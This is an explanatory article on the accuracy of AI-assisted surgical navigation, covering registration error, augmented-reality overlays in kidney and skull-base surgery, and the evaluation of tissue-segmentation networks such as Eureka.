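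Nobody knows *q* during an operation, so navigation systems tend to display the remaining misfit at the matched points, the square root of the smallest *E*. This is a poor guide to the error at a tumour several centimetres away, because a small rotation moves distant points more than near ones. Turning a model by an angle θ moves a point at distance *r* from the pivot by 2r sin(θ/2). A rotation of 2 degrees moves a point 10 mm from the pivot by 0.35 mm, which is hard to distinguish from the errors in locating the markers. It moves a target 50 mm from the pivot by about 1.7 mm and one 100 mm away by 3.5 mm.

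Fitzpatrick's formula for the expected squared error makes this more general:

TRE² ≈ (FLE²/N) · [1 + ⅓(d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

FLE is the typical error in locating one marker. The formula uses the three principal axes of the marker arrangement, which run through its centre. The target's distance from axis *k* is *dₖ*, and *fₖ* is the markers' root-mean-square distance from that axis.

If four markers sit at the corners of a 40 mm square and each is located with an error of 1 mm, the expected target error is 0.5 mm at the centre of the square and 1.1 mm at a point 50 mm beneath it. If the square shrinks to 20 mm, the error at the deep point rises to 2.1 mm. The expected misfit at the markers depends only on the number of markers and the error in locating them, so it is about 0.7 mm for both squares and would not alert the surgeon to the larger error.

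Fitzpatrick (2009) proved in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated* that, to a close approximation, a patient's misfit carries no information about that patient's target error, even when the misfit is unusually low. The proof assumes that the system's marker errors are normally distributed and don't change in size. Fitzpatrick then simulated 100,000 alignments with four markers on top of the head and a target near the base of the skull, and found a correlation of 0.004 between misfit and target error. *Geometrical analysis of registration errors in point-based rigid-body registration using invariants* also notes reports of low correlations in clinical practice.

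A very large misfit is still a useful warning that a marker may have moved. But deleting the worst-fitting marker is usually a mistake. In Fitzpatrick's simulations, this lowered the average misfit but raised the average target error. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998) found in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration* that accuracy is generally worst near the markers that line up best.

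The formula gives a smaller error when there are many markers, spread far apart, not close to a single line, and centred on the target. This is difficult to achieve in keyhole surgery because the endoscope shows only a small patch on one side of the organ, so the matched points sit close together and the tumour may lie well below them.

### Matching surfaces

Because soft organs have few distinct points, software often matches whole surfaces instead. A common method, iterative closest point, starts from a rough alignment, pairs each point on the reconstructed surface with the nearest point on the scan model, and solves the least-squares problem for those pairs. It then finds new nearest points and repeats until the model stops moving.

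Because the pairs are only guesses, a poor starting position can lead to a poor alignment. On a smooth, rounded organ, the model can also slide or turn with little change in the fit. Docea and colleagues had such problems even though they used pig cadavers, a precise surface camera and an optical tracker to supply the starting position. Some of their alignments were implausible, and the team had to pick the best one by eye or correct it by hand.

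The software also has to identify the organ in the picture. If it mistakes fat for kidney, it will try to fit the scan to the fat. Margue, Chandelon and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Kidney Image Segmentation During Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, trained a network to identify the kidney in recordings of 131 robotic partial nephrectomies, operations that remove a tumour and leave the rest of the kidney. The network's average Dice score was 0.75 on 3,137 validation images, while trained human annotators reached median scores of 0.91 to 0.95 against an expert on a separate set. The network did worse while surgeons were cutting out the tumour and repairing the kidney.

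### Locating the instruments

Once the scan is aligned with the organ, a navigation system may also show where an instrument tip lies relative to the tumour. There are four main ways to find the tip.

In optical tracking, a pair of infrared cameras beside the operating table locates reflective spheres on the part of the instrument outside the body, and software calculates the tip's position from the instrument's known shape. A nurse, a drape or a robot arm can block the cameras' view, and blood on a sphere can shift its apparent centre. Angular errors grow along the shaft, so an error of half a degree shifts the tip's calculated position by 2.6 mm over 300 mm, and bending in the shaft adds to the error. In head surgery, the cameras usually also track a reference frame fixed relative to the skull. If someone bumps the frame, the whole scan shifts out of alignment with the head.

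Docea and colleagues tracked their endoscope this way and calibrated the offset between the spheres and the lens. The measured tissue surface, drawn from the tracked position, still did not line up with the endoscope's picture, so they corrected the position by matching features in the images.

Electromagnetic tracking needs no clear line of sight, so it can follow a flexible instrument deep in the body. A generator beside the patient produces a weak, changing magnetic field, and the voltage in a tiny coil inside the instrument, near its tip, depends on the coil's position and direction. Metal in steel tools, the operating table and a robot's arms and motors can distort the field, and a distorted reading may look normal.

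A surgical robot has sensors in its joints. Software uses their readings to calculate the tip's position and orientation relative to the robot's base, by multiplying the transformations from one joint to the next, T = T₁T₂…Tₙ. This works through smoke and blood and when the tip is out of sight. However, small errors add up along the arm, cables stretch, and the patient's body wall can push an instrument sideways. The camera sits on a different arm from the instruments, so locating an instrument relative to the camera combines the errors of two arms. Joint sensors also don't measure the organ's position.

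Video gives the instrument's position relative to the camera, which is the position that matters most for an overlay. A network finds the instrument tip in both images from the stereo endoscope, which gives its depth. The network can fail when smoke, blood or tissue hides the tip, and it can't locate an instrument that has left the picture. Video can correct the slowly changing offset in the joint sensor readings, and those readings can fill short gaps in the video.

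### How organs move and change shape

A rigid alignment can become wrong within a minute of the operation starting, and in abdominal keyhole surgery it may be wrong from the beginning. The scan shows the liver before the team inflates the abdomen with carbon dioxide to make room, and the gas presses on the liver and changes its shape. The patient may also have lain flat for the scan but on one side for the operation.

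Breathing moves the liver and kidneys up and down, often by a centimetre or more. This movement is fairly regular under a ventilator, so software can follow it. Alternatively, the anaesthetist can briefly pause the ventilator while the team aligns the model.

Brain shift is harder to detect. When a surgeon opens the skull and the membrane beneath it, fluid drains and the brain can sink by a centimetre or more. Swelling and the removal of a tumour move it further. The markers on the skull do not move with the brain, so their misfit stays as small as before and does not reveal the shift. Operations through the nose on the base of the skull largely avoid this problem because their main landmarks are bone.

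The surgeon causes much of the remaining movement. During a partial nephrectomy, the team frees the kidney from its fat, turns it to reach the tumour and pulls on it while cutting. *AI for augmented reality in robot-assisted surgery*, a research project page, notes that a manually placed model doesn't follow these movements, so somebody has to readjust it repeatedly, which can lengthen the operation. Cutting also removes landmarks used to align the model. In *The application of augmented reality technology in endoscopic pituitary adenoma surgery* (2025), Zhang, Shi and colleagues aligned their model to thin bony walls in the sinus, but the surgeons later drilled these away, so the team had to switch to landmarks that were still there.

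### Estimating what happened below the surface

A biomechanical model tries to work out how the inside of an organ moved from the movement of its surface. The software divides the organ into thousands of small tetrahedra and assigns each a stiffness. For small deformations, a matrix *K* relates the displacements of all the corners, *u*, to the forces on them: Ku = f. The camera doesn't measure those forces, so one approach is to look for the displacements that minimise

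½uᵀKu + λ Σ |xⱼ + uⱼ − yⱼ|²

The first term is the energy needed to deform the organ. The second is the mismatch between visible points on the model, *xⱼ + uⱼ*, and the surface reconstructed from the camera images, *yⱼ*. The weight λ sets how closely the model must match that surface. The solution moves the tumour along with the tissue around it.

The estimate of the tumour's position is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the camera image. A scarred liver is stiffer than a healthy one, and ordinary CT doesn't measure the difference. Ligaments and neighbouring organs hold the hidden side in ways that vary between patients. Different assumptions about stiffness and attachments can therefore produce the same visible surface but place the tumour differently. After a cut, the software also has to split the mesh, which requires knowing how deep the blade went.

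Learned models replace most of the calculation with a neural network. Developers typically simulate thousands of deformations with a biomechanical model and train the network to predict the full displacement from a partial surface. The trained network is fast enough to use during surgery, but it inherits the simulator's assumptions. A network can also learn from tracked points. Docea and colleagues describe their earlier attempt to use tissue still in view to predict where points had moved after leaving the picture.

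Ultrasound or a new scan during the operation can show the tumour itself, which neither kind of model does, so they are the natural way to check an overlay of a deep target.

### Overlays in robotic kidney and prostate surgery

Surgeons in and around Turin have run the longest series of experiments with automatic overlays. Because kidneys are similar in colour to the tissue around them, Amparore, Checcucci and colleagues injected a dye that glows under near-infrared light, and software anchored the 3D model to the glowing shape (*Indocyanine Green Drives Computer Vision Based 3D Augmented Reality*, 2022). *Artificial Intelligence in Urologic Robotic Oncologic Surgery* (2024), a review, reports ten robotic operations with this system. Amparore and colleagues acknowledged that the anchoring went wrong when the kidney changed shape.

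The group then used machine learning to recognise the kidney. In *Computer Vision and Machine-Learning Techniques for Automatic 3D Virtual Images Overlapping*, Amparore, Sica and colleagues (2024) tried to place the model in the da Vinci console automatically. Leszczyńska, Obuchowicz and colleagues (2025) report in *The Integration of Artificial Intelligence into Robotic Cancer Surgery* that the study covered 20 patients.

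*Automatic 3D Augmented-Reality Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy Using Machine Learning* (Piana, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of how such a system fails. The program, iKidney, estimated the kidney's rotation from its centre, its size and the direction of its long and short axes. In 13 robotic operations, it took a median of 11 seconds to place the model. It failed completely in one patient, and the surgeon found the tumour with ultrasound instead. The overlay also failed temporarily in one patient in a static scene and in one or two during movement (the paper gives both numbers). An assistant still had to check and refine the alignment.

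No patient in the series had cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. That is encouraging, but a highly experienced surgeon did every operation and the study had no comparison group. Piana and colleagues didn't measure the distance between the displayed tumour and the real one, so even the operations without a recorded failure may have had errors of several millimetres.

*Artificial Intelligence Based Augmented Reality Navigation in Minimally Invasive Partial Nephrectomy* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared operations with and without the overlay. Of the 105 patients, who had either robotic or laparoscopic surgery, 46 had the operation with the overlay. The surgeon indicated one or two points, and the software set the model's size, rotation and transparency. Surgeons with the overlay exposed the vessels entering the kidney faster, especially where the anatomy was complicated. Total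 operating time, blood loss, complications and warm ischaemia time (how long the kidney goes without blood) were similar in the two groups.

Leszczyńska and colleagues say that the systems from Amparore's and Shi's teams both reduce warm ischaemia time, but Shi's results don't support this. Finding the vessels sooner is a benefit, but it is an early step of the operation and doesn't show that the overlay helped surgeons cut around a tumour.

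Other kidney studies report better results for patients. Katsimperis, Kostakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Genitourinary Cancer Surgery*, review work by Porpiglia's group in which surgeons guided by 3D models more often clamped only the arteries feeding the tumour, and patients had better short-term kidney function. In a study by Kobayashi's group, patients kept 90.0% of their healthy kidney tissue with navigation and 83.5% without it. These gains are hard to credit to accurate alignment, because a surgeon who has studied a good 3D model may choose the right artery to clamp even if the overlay is 5 mm out of place. The models Porpiglia's group used have been on sale since about 2018, whereas iKidney is still a research prototype.

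*Recent Advances in Robotic Surgery for Urologic Tumors* (2024) credits Porpiglia's group with first combining MRI-based 3D models and overlays in robotic prostate removal. Later software could use the urinary catheter as a landmark because it has a known shape and is easy to recognise. *Artificial Intelligence in Surgical Training for Kidney Cancer* (2023) describes a system in which one network separates the structures in the image and another calculates the rotation about three axes. The catheter runs through the prostate, so it is close to the target, but the soft gland can still bend or shift around it, and software can't detect that from the catheter's position.

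### Errors on printed models and in patients

Rubat Baleuri and colleagues placed ten printed kidneys in a training box and filmed them with a da Vinci endoscope. Three operators aligned the virtual kidney by hand, and software then tracked it as the camera moved. Zhang and colleagues tested their pituitary system on five printed skulls, with three surgeons and no robot. In *Trackerless Augmented Reality Navigation for Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Jagadeesan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran their software on stereo video of real kidneys, recorded during 20 robotic operations.

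| Measured on | What the error describes | Mean (mm) | Range (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed kidneys (Rubat Baleuri and colleagues) | Tumour edge on the kidney surface, aligned by hand | 5.23 | 0.45 to 9.23 |
| Printed kidneys (Rubat Baleuri and colleagues) | Same edge, tracked by software | 4.88 | All below 10 |
| Printed skulls (Zhang and colleagues) | Outline of the carotid artery in the image | 2.23 | 1.36 to 3.45 |
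| Patients' kidneys, recorded video (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | Kidney surface | 1.47 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| Patients' kidneys, recorded video (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | Anatomical landmarks | 4.3 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Patients' kidneys, recorded video (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | Localisation | 2.6 | 0.7 to 5.2 |

The printed-kidney team had set a limit of 5 mm in advance, based on the margin of healthy tissue that surgeons usually remove with a tumour. The overall mean error of 4.91 mm is within that limit only because it pools the two rows of the table, and alignment by hand missed the limit. Kidneys that an operator had aligned poorly at the start tended to stay misaligned during tracking. The kidneys were rigid and sprayed to remove reflections, and there was no blood or smoke. Error in the reference positions may have inflated the measured error a little, but the error in a living kidney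 is still likely to be larger, particularly below the surface.

The figures from patients only appear to contradict this. The 1.47 mm is the error at the surface, which the software had used to align the model, so it is the figure most likely to make the software look more accurate than it is. The error at anatomical landmarks was almost three times as large. Jagadeesan and colleagues worked from recordings, so no surgeon relied on these overlays while cutting, and the results don't show whether patients would benefit.

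Zhang and colleagues aimed for an error of 2 mm or less on the skulls. Their mean was slightly higher, but they argued that the result was acceptable because its 95% confidence interval, 1.91 to 2.54 mm, included 2 mm. This argument is weak because most of the interval is above 2 mm. They also compared outlines in the endoscope's image, a method that can miss errors towards or away from the camera.

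A few millimetres matter in this area because the carotid arteries run beside the surgeon's path. The FDA has received reports of injuries in operations on the nearby sinuses that used the TruDi navigation system. Zhang and colleagues then used their overlay in seven patients and checked it against a conventional navigation system, but they did not measure the target error. Two patients had leaks of the fluid around the brain, which the surgeons repaired during the operation, and two had a temporary hormone disorder.

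Tortolero and colleagues used an optically tracked endoscope in 18 operations of the same type, also without a robot. Surgeons removed the whole tumour in 12 patients, and three needed another repair for a fluid leak. We cannot tell whether the overlay affected either number, because the study had no comparison group and did not report alignment error in millimetres.

Rubat Baleuri and colleagues plan to measure the error during live robotic operations. Surgeons normally burn a line on the kidney around the tumour before cutting, and the team will calculate the distance between that line and the edge of the virtual tumour. This would measure the error while the patient is breathing and the surgeon needs the overlay. However, it would measure the error only at the surface, and the surgeon's line is itself a judgement about where the tumour ends.

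## Recognising tissue in ordinary endoscope video

A segmentation network uses only the endoscope picture, so it avoids the registration errors that put an overlay several millimetres out of place. Current networks outline large organs such as the liver well, but their Dice scores for nerves and loose connective tissue are much lower, roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in published tests. Blood in the picture can reduce a score to nearly zero.

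### Training a network on surgeons' drawings

Training starts with still frames on which people have outlined the structure to be recognised. Kinoshita, Maruyama and colleagues (2024), in *An artificial intelligence-based nerve recognition model is useful as surgical support technology*, used 740 images from videos of da Vinci and laparoscopic rectal cancer surgery. Three surgeons and an artist they had taught to recognise nerves drew the outlines.

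The team trained a U-Net, a common type of network for medical images. It shrinks the image in stages, so that each point summarises a progressively larger area, and then enlarges it to full size. The wider view is necessary because a pale strand may be recognisable as a nerve only from its surroundings. Links between the shrinking and enlarging halves carry across the fine detail needed to make the colour follow the strand's edge.

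During training, a loss function measures how far the network's score for each pixel *i*, written *pᵢ*, is from the drawing. The usual one is cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here *N* is the number of pixels, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the expert marked the pixel and 0 if not. A nerve pixel with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The software calculates how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many passes through the images.

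Cross-entropy counts every pixel equally, which is a problem for small structures. If a nerve covers 1% of the frame, a network that marks nothing still labels 99% of the pixels correctly. Developers can give the nerve pixels extra weight, or use a loss based on the Dice score, 1 − 2Σpᵢyᵢ / (Σpᵢ + Σyᵢ), where background pixels correctly left unmarked add nothing to the sums.

The network's weights stay fixed during an operation. Each frame passes through the network once, and the software colours the pixels whose score is above a threshold. Kinoshita and colleagues' model does this 60 times a second and colours the nerves yellow-green. Developers often set the threshold at 0.5 by convention, with no medical basis. At a lower threshold, the software colours more of the nerve but also more tissue that isn't nerve, so the right setting depends on whether missing nerve or mislabelling other tissue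 is worse for the patient.

### What large pretrained models changed

Drawing outlines takes up surgeons' time, and most public collections of outlined images are small. CholecSeg8k, a widely used set of gallbladder images, has 8,080 frames from only 17 videos. Pretraining reduces the need for outlines. Developers first train a large network on video without outlines, for example by hiding part of each frame and having the network predict what is missing. The network learns common shapes, textures and movements this way, and the developers then use expert outlines to teach it which of them are nerve, duct or fat. *SurgMotion* (2026) describes a pretraining collection of 3,658 hours of surgical video from 50 sources.

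SAM2 and SAM3, general-purpose models from Meta, can outline and follow almost any object in everyday video, but they do less well on surgical video. *SurgSLOT* (2025) reports that they scored 64.2 and 67.1 out of 100 on surgical video, using a measure that combines overlap and edge accuracy. MedSAM2, a version tuned on medical images, scored only 42.5. Versions adapted and trained on surgical video reached 81.0 and 82.8. These results cover instruments as well as tissue.

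SAM2 also needs a user to indicate each target and doesn't name the anatomy, as de Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2026) point out in *ATLAS*. A surgeon must therefore find a structure such as the ureter before the software can outline it. SAM3 accepts a named concept instead, but only one at a time, and it learned its concepts from general images.

De Jong and colleagues used a tracking program to speed up the labelling. Two research fellows outlined the first frame of each of 502 clips, and the program carried the outlines through the rest. When the outlines drifted, the fellows corrected the frame and restarted the program from there. A surgeon checked every first frame, and another expert reviewed each whole clip. This produced 121,018 labelled frames from 100 videos of 14 kinds of laparoscopic and robotic operation. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the total overstates the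 variety in the data, but no earlier public collection that the team lists covers more than one kind of operation.

Their model starts from a network pretrained on surgical video. It divides each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them together with a set of "queries", lists of numbers that each come to represent one structure. It passes the queries from one frame to the next, which keeps the labels steady. Extra queries encode which operation is under way and how far it has progressed, because surgeons also use this context to identify what they see. The model reached a Dice score of 0.70 at 76 frames a second. The score covers 41 classes, some of them rare in the data, so it gives little idea of how well the model finds any one nerve or duct.

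### From organs to nerves and ureters

Scores fall steeply as the target gets thinner and its edges less distinct. Some studies report intersection over union (IoU), which is TP / (TP + FP + FN), instead of the Dice score. For a single image, Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), but the conversions below are approximate because the published figures are averages. Two of the table's sources are *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, and *AI-based visualization of loose connective tissue as a dissectable layer* (Kumazu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025), the main accuracy study of Eureka.

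| Target | Operation | Published score | Approximate Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver (Kinoshita and colleagues, citing earlier work) | Laparoscopic gallbladder removal | IoU 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gallbladder (same source) | Laparoscopic gallbladder removal | IoU 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Cystic duct and artery (Cosma and colleagues) | Laparoscopic gallbladder removal | IoU 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Loose connective tissue (Kumazu and colleagues) | Stomach, bowel and hernia surgery; da Vinci Xi or Olympus video | Dice 0.46 | 0.46 |
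| Nerves (Kinoshita and colleagues) | Rectal cancer surgery; da Vinci or laparoscopic | Dice 0.44 | 0.44 |

The liver is large, fairly uniform in colour and easy to tell from its neighbours. Loose connective tissue is a web of fine fibres that is easiest to see when the surgeon pulls it taut. *Universalization of the operative strategy by systematic mesogastric excision for stomach cancer* explains that surgeons can follow this tissue to remove the target with its covering intact and leave the protective covering on the organs they want to keep.

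Small sideways shifts lower the Dice scores of thin structures, which are also harder to recognise. A nerve can look like a strand of connective tissue and often has no clear edge against the tissue around it. Developers shrink images to save computing time, but this can remove a thin structure almost entirely. In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) reduced every frame to a height of 128 pixels and found that higher resolution brought no improvement, but their targets were broad zones. A strand 8 pixels wide in a frame 1,080 pixels high would be about one pixel wide after the same reduction.

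A ureter is thicker than most of these nerves and is recognisable by its slow waves of contraction, but a network can't detect that movement in a single still frame. The ureter also tends to lie beneath a membrane and fat. LBC's *New AI tool which colour-codes the human body during surgery* reported Eureka's first use outside Japan, in a London bowel operation in June 2026, and quoted the surgeon Kapil Sahnan describing the tool as identifying "hidden structures which perhaps you can't see". Eureka may pick out a structure that the surgeon has overlooked, but it can't mark a ureter that is completely covered by fat, because the ureter doesn't appear in the image.

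The Dice score handles such frames badly. If the expert outlines nothing and the model marks a single pixel, the score is 0, and if neither marks anything, it is 0 divided by 0. Researchers therefore tend to test on frames in which the target is clearly present. Kumazu and colleagues chose images with loose connective tissue clearly visible in the centre. Such a test can't show how often the software marks a structure that isn't in the frame, and a wrongly marked ureter could mislead a surgeon about where the real one runs.

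### Why experts' drawings disagree

For the cystic duct and artery, Cosma and colleagues report an IoU of 0.65 between the model and the reference, and 0.70 between human annotators. The model came close to the practical limit in that test, which was about 0.70 because no model can be expected to match one annotator's drawing much better than a second annotator does.

The reference labels for nerves may be wrong. Kinoshita and colleagues worked from images and could not confirm under a microscope that a marked strand was a nerve, so they called their targets "nerve-like structures". Recognising them also depends heavily on the surgeon's training. Four colorectal specialists averaged 11.75 points out of 12 when asked to mark the nerves that experts had identified in one scene. Six gastrointestinal surgeons from other specialities averaged 5.17, so reference labels drawn by them would have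 been very different.

Research teams usually settle disagreements by consensus. In the Eureka study, a surgeon from outside the company outlined the area of connective tissue, the research team painted in the fibres, and the surgeon sent the drawing back until it needed no more changes. A second surgeon then repeated the check. The result is a single drawing that does not show where the surgeons had been unsure.

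Random slips mostly cancel out over thousands of training drawings, but shared mistakes don't. If all the annotators overlook the same faint type of nerve, the network learns to leave it unmarked, and a test based on drawings with the same omission counts this as correct.

Kumazu and colleagues also asked ten surgeons to compare three versions of 25 images, one from Eureka, one from the research team and one from outside surgeons, without knowing which was which. Five surgeons most often chose Eureka's version as the closest to their own view, but seven most often chose it as the furthest away. The researchers concluded that Eureka was about as accurate as experienced surgeons. However, they had first removed images with obvious false markings, so the comparison left out Eureka's most glaring mistakes.

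### Eureka's score, pixel by pixel

Eureka grew out of a model for robotic stomach surgery that Kumazu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) described in *Automated segmentation by deep learning of loose connective tissue fibers*. The team trained the newer version on more than 30,000 annotated portions of fibre from 60 videos and tested it on 50 still images from 25 other operations: ten on the stomach, ten on the large bowel and five hernia repairs. Thirty images came from an Olympus laparoscopic system and 20 from a da Vinci Xi.

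With a threshold of 0.5, the mean Dice score was 0.46 and the mean recall was 0.53. Suppose an image has 100 pixels of real connective tissue. A recall of 0.53 means that Eureka finds 53 and misses 47. The number of wrongly marked pixels then follows from the Dice formula:

0.46 = (2 × 53) / (2 × 53 + FP + 47), so FP ≈ 77

Eureka would therefore colour about 130 pixels, of which 77, or nearly six in ten, would lie outside the experts' drawing. These counts are only an illustration, because the two published figures are averages over 50 images and averages of ratios don't combine exactly. Scores varied widely between images, from 0.16 to 0.62 for Dice and from 0.23 to 0.78 for recall.

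Surgeons who looked at the same images were much more positive. In 92% of 500 ratings, they judged that Eureka had found about three-quarters or more of the connective tissue. They saw no false markings in 47% of the ratings, and considered the false markings unacceptable in only four ratings.

The pixel score causes part of this gap. When a fibre is only a few pixels wide, colour just beside it counts as both a miss and a false marking, although a surgeon would see a correctly marked fibre. But the surgeons' ratings are probably too high. They saw the plain image beside Eureka's version, which may have influenced what they recognised as connective tissue. Kinoshita and colleagues' nerve test also suggests that such ratings are lenient. In their worst frame, the Dice score was 0.047, meaning that the model missed or misplaced almost everything, yet surgeons rated its usefulness at 2.4 out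 of 4. Across all 60 frames, the correlation between the Dice score and usefulness was only 0.52.

A Dice score of 0.46 can still be good enough for finding a layer, since even broken patches of colour can show the surgeon where it runs. The same score would be worrying for a nerve that the surgeon must not cut, because the unmarked part might include the stretch in front of the scissors.

Kumazu and colleagues found false markings mainly on instruments or in places that plainly contained no connective tissue, where they are easy to dismiss. False colour on a small nerve or vessel beside the real layer would be far more dangerous, because the surgeon takes the colour to mean "separate here". The Dice score and recall don't distinguish between these errors, so a better test for this use would count how often the colour falls on something the surgeon should preserve.

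### Eureka on three robots

A network trained on video from one camera may do worse on video from another. In *Artificial intelligence-supported system of surgical anatomy recognition*, Okumura, Tsunoda and colleagues (2025) therefore compared Eureka on recordings from three robots: the da Vinci Xi, Medtronic's Hugo and the Japanese hinotori. They took 15 frames per robot from stomach cancer operations and had five qualified surgeons mark the connective tissue and the pancreas.

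Okumura and colleagues found no significant differences between the robots. The P values for the three pairs of robots were 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90 for the connective tissue Dice scores, and ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 for the pancreas. The team took this as a sign that Eureka works regardless of the robot.

The data can't support such a firm conclusion. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the robots were really equal. A high value means the results are compatible with equality, but in a small study they are also compatible with a real difference. If scores vary between frames as much as in Kumazu and colleagues' test, where the standard deviation was 0.10, a comparison of 15 frames with 15 others has a margin of error of about 0.07. Such a comparison would miss a true difference of 0.05 about seven times in ten. Frames from the same operation also resemble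 each other, which makes the real margin wider.

To show equivalent performance, researchers would have to set the largest acceptable difference beforehand and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.05 and the same variation between frames, this would take roughly 70 independent frames per robot. The three-robot study is still useful because it shows that a complete failure on Hugo or hinotori is unlikely, at least in stomach surgery at one hospital.

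### Safe and dangerous zones

In gallbladder surgery, the most serious common error is to mistake the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cut it. Some teams have therefore trained networks to colour the areas where it is safe or dangerous to cut. The review *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes how the surgeon Amin Madani's team did this. They took ten frames from each of 290 laparoscopic videos, from before the surgeon clipped and cut the cystic structures. Three experts drew a "Go" zone close to the lower edge of the gallbladder and a "No-Go" zone deeper in, towards the liver's main vessels and ducts. A fourth expert reviewed the drawings.

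These zones mark where an expert would be willing to cut, not a boundary in the tissue, so they depend on how the surgeon is holding the gallbladder and how much is already exposed. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026) instead defined their "alert zone" by anatomy, as the tissue below a line between named landmarks. This should make the drawings more consistent, as long as the surgeon can see the landmarks.

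Madani's model scored 0.70 for Go zones and 0.83 for No-Go zones on F1, which is the same as the Dice score when the units are pixels. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* reports that a later model found 82% of the safe zone, but only 48% of the area it marked as safe was inside the experts' drawing. The figure doesn't show whether the rest was harmless background or included dangerous tissue. Wrongly marking tissue as safe is worse than missing safe tissue, so a developer should accept a smaller safe zone in return for fewer false markings.

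Madani now uses such an overlay in live operations at Toronto General Hospital. Gazete Oksijen's *Neşterin yanında algoritma* (2026), a Turkish translation of a New York Times report, describes green and red areas appearing on a large monitor during a gallbladder removal. Madani's colleague Timothy Jackson suggested adding yellow for areas that always need human judgement. This is sensible, since experts are likely to disagree most where green meets red.

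### Other hospitals and other cameras

Distribution shift often comes from equipment. In *RobustSurg*, Ali, Richards and colleagues (2025) list differences between hospitals in colour, image proportions, camera orientation and makes of instrument, as well as differences between patients. Surgeons adjust to these differences easily, but a network may rely on the colours of one camera.

Cosma and colleagues report that, in external validation, the Go and No-Go model's score for safe zones fell from 0.70 to 0.58, while its score for dangerous zones fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. The model found just 52% of the safe zone, yet it classified 92% of all pixels correctly, probably because most of the picture was background. Reporting only the 92% would hide the main problem, which is the model's poor detection of safe zones.

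The way researchers divide their data can also hide a network's poor performance on new patients. Cosma and colleagues describe a network with a mean IoU of 0.96 on CholecSeg8k that missed large parts of the anatomy in images from another collection. Its developers had split the data at random by image. Because the dataset has only 17 videos, many test frames were nearly identical to training frames from the same operation, so the network could score well by overfitting to those patients. A fair split puts all of a patient's frames in either the training set or the test set.

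Ali and colleagues tried to make a network less sensitive to differences in lighting and colour between videos. Their method rescales the network's internal signals for each image to a standard average and spread, which removes much of the effect of these differences. This also removes some contrasts that help to tell tissues apart, so a second step restores the useful ones. They trained the network on CholecSeg8k and tested it on gallbladder operations from two other centres, where the method improved mean IoU by nearly 23% over a standard network. The size of the improvement shows how badly the standard network performed on videos from new centres, though better annotations and more varied training videos may be a simpler remedy.

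### Shortcuts that a normal test misses

Surgeons usually work in the safe zone, so the instrument tip and the brightest light tend to be there in training videos. A network can learn to colour the tissue around the instrument as safe without recognising any anatomy. Protserov and colleagues tested this with 2,627 images from laparoscopic gallbladder operations at 136 institutions.

They first looked for pairs of frames in which the instrument had moved but the tissue had not. A perfect model would colour both frames identically. The Dice overlap between the two predictions averaged 0.87, but was 0.67 in the worst clip. Next, they used software to brighten a spot inside the predicted safe zone. On average, 5% of the pixels that the model had labelled dangerous switched to safe, and another 5% switched to background.

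The team then retrained the model on images with instruments pasted in at random places. With two instruments per image, the overlap in the worst clip rose to 0.77. Pasting in black shapes with the same outlines made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the realistic instruments, not just from covering parts of the picture. When the model was trained with random bright spots, the rate of switching from dangerous to safe fell from 5% to 1.5%.

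Neither change affected the model's ordinary test score much. Protserov and colleagues had expected this, because experienced surgeons also placed the instruments and light in the test videos, so the shortcut gave the right answer there too. Even videos from a new hospital would not reveal the shortcut if the surgeons there worked in the same way. The shortcut is most dangerous when a trainee strays towards the bile duct, because a safe zone that follows the instrument would make the mistake look safe. The researchers haven't yet tested this with less experienced surgeons.

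### Bleeding, scars, obesity and unusual anatomy

Tissue recognition would be most useful in difficult cases, but researchers often leave them out. Kumazu and colleagues excluded images in which blood or smoke obscured the connective tissue, or in which inflammation or earlier treatment had altered it. They also excluded scenes in which the operation was not going smoothly. Eureka's Dice score of 0.46 was therefore measured under fairly good conditions.

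Blood hides fine structures and tints everything around them the same colour. It caused the nerve model's worst result, a Dice score of 0.047 on one frame, compared with an average of 0.442. One frame can't show how the model usually performs during bleeding, but it does show how badly a network can fail when the picture changes. Cosma and colleagues describe using a second network to redraw the bloody image as it might look without blood before the software labels it. This improved the Dice score in a test on 99 images from 20 patients. However, the redrawn tissue is a guess and may include invented anatomy, as may the filled-in surfaces in 3D reconstruction.

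Scar tissue makes separate layers stick together, so the boundary the network was trained to find may no longer exist. Cosma and colleagues report that one team trained a model to recognise scar tissue instead, using video from 21 operations for acute gallbladder inflammation, and reached a Dice score of 0.61. Recognising the scar may be more useful than searching for a normal layer, because the surgeon then knows that the usual landmarks are unreliable.

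There are hardly any figures on how well tissue recognition works in obese patients or repeat surgery. In *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence*, Mita, Mineta and colleagues (2026) used Eureka α in laparoscopic hernia repairs but excluded repeat operations. Their patients had an average body mass index of about 24, and the researchers say the system's performance is unclear in heavier patients, whose fat may cover the landmarks. Hospitals in countries with more obesity can't assume that the accuracy measured on Japanese patients will apply to their own.

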